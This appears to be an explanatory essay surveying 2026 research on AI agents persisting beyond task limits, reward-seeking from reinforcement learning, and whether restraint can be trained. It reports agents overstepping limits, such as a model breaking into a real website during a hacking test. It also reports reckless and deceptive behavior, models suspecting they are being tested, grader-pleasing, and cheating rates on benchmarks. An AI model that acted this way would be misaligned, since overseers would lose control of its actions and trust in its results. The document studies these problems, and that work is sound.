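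Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also far more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from this suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was seeing were fake.

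In other incidents too, a stuck agent widened its search. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company in a test. When it couldn't reach the company, it found and broke into a real website with the same name. This was more excusable, because Anthropic says it had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, when a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned its records for similar cases, including a closer review of 9.2 million transcripts, and found none as bad beyond the four it already knew about.

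Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5 in Anthropic's most capable line, also showed such behavior. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved" over internal versions, but wrote that reckless and deceptive behavior did not seem "completely absent".

All these cases come from hacking tests, where the task is to break into systems and it can be hard to tell a real target from a simulated one. They are strong evidence that capable agents sometimes go beyond the limits of a task to finish it, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI would keep acquiring money or computers afterward, because none of the tests gave a model a reason to.

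### Why training might reward persistence

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favors finishing tasks causes the behavior, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, offers some evidence from a different model. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Pleasing the grader earns a high reward on almost any task, so more training gives a model more chances to learn to do it.

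*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One replication doesn't overturn the finding about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

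For example, suppose developers can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they spend them all on one game, the AI has 10,000 chances to learn a trick that works only in that game. If they spread them evenly over 1,000 games, the AI has only ten chances to learn each such trick, but it still has 10,000 chances to learn a habit that helps in every game. Such habits include working out how the grader keeps score and refusing to give up. Getting more resources might be another, but only if the training environments let the AI acquire and use them.

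Restraint could also be a general habit, if most environments rewarded it. But an environment that scores only the final result gives nothing to an AI that honestly stops and full marks to one that cheats without getting caught. Broken or impossible tasks are the worst, because cheating is the only way to score on them.

### Can developers train restraint directly?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the reply that developers could build a large set of practice problems that penalize an AI for doing more than a problem needs, or for persisting when it should give up. They think companies wouldn't do this because it would hurt profits, and that even a huge international effort would produce only a "surface patch". In their view, the AI would act lazy and turn down some temptations, but it would lose that laziness if developers trained it until it could cure cancer.

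Recent experiments give some reason for optimism about current models. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes how OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behavior such as deception and cheating, including tests in subjects the training hadn't covered. Later harmful training also did less to undo the good traits. This is evidence that training can teach more than narrow habits. But knowing when to stop was not among the listed traits, and a trait that helps customers may be easier to keep than one that leaves their tasks unfinished.

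Another experiment points to a limit. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst practice tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks. Everywhere else it behaved as well as the ordinary model, and it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that a grader would score its answer and making the grader visible.

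Yudkowsky and Soares could take this as support, because the model's good behavior disappeared when the situation looked like a graded task. But its bad habits were just as shallow, since they didn't spread to the rest of its behavior. The experiment suggests that a model can have two sets of habits and use one or the other depending on the setting. An AI might then show restraint as an assistant but not as an agent on a difficult job. There was a similar gap between what Mythos 5 said about the attack and what it did.

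Cheating has become rarer in the best models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a 25-scenario test by the company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. Several other companies' models cheated more than 10 percent of the time. Gray Swan points out that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and one that cheats 4.1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance.

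Lower rates on tests like these don't show what a much more capable AI would do with options that no current model has. Yudkowsky makes this point about a friend who seems to have no ambition. Nobody has offered the friend the universe, so we can't conclude that he would turn it down. Developers can't safely make that offer to an AI, but they could test a smaller version of the helper argument today. They could train a model to spare itself effort, give it a long series of dull tasks and the tools to train another model to do them, and see whether it trains the helper and how hard it makes the helper work.
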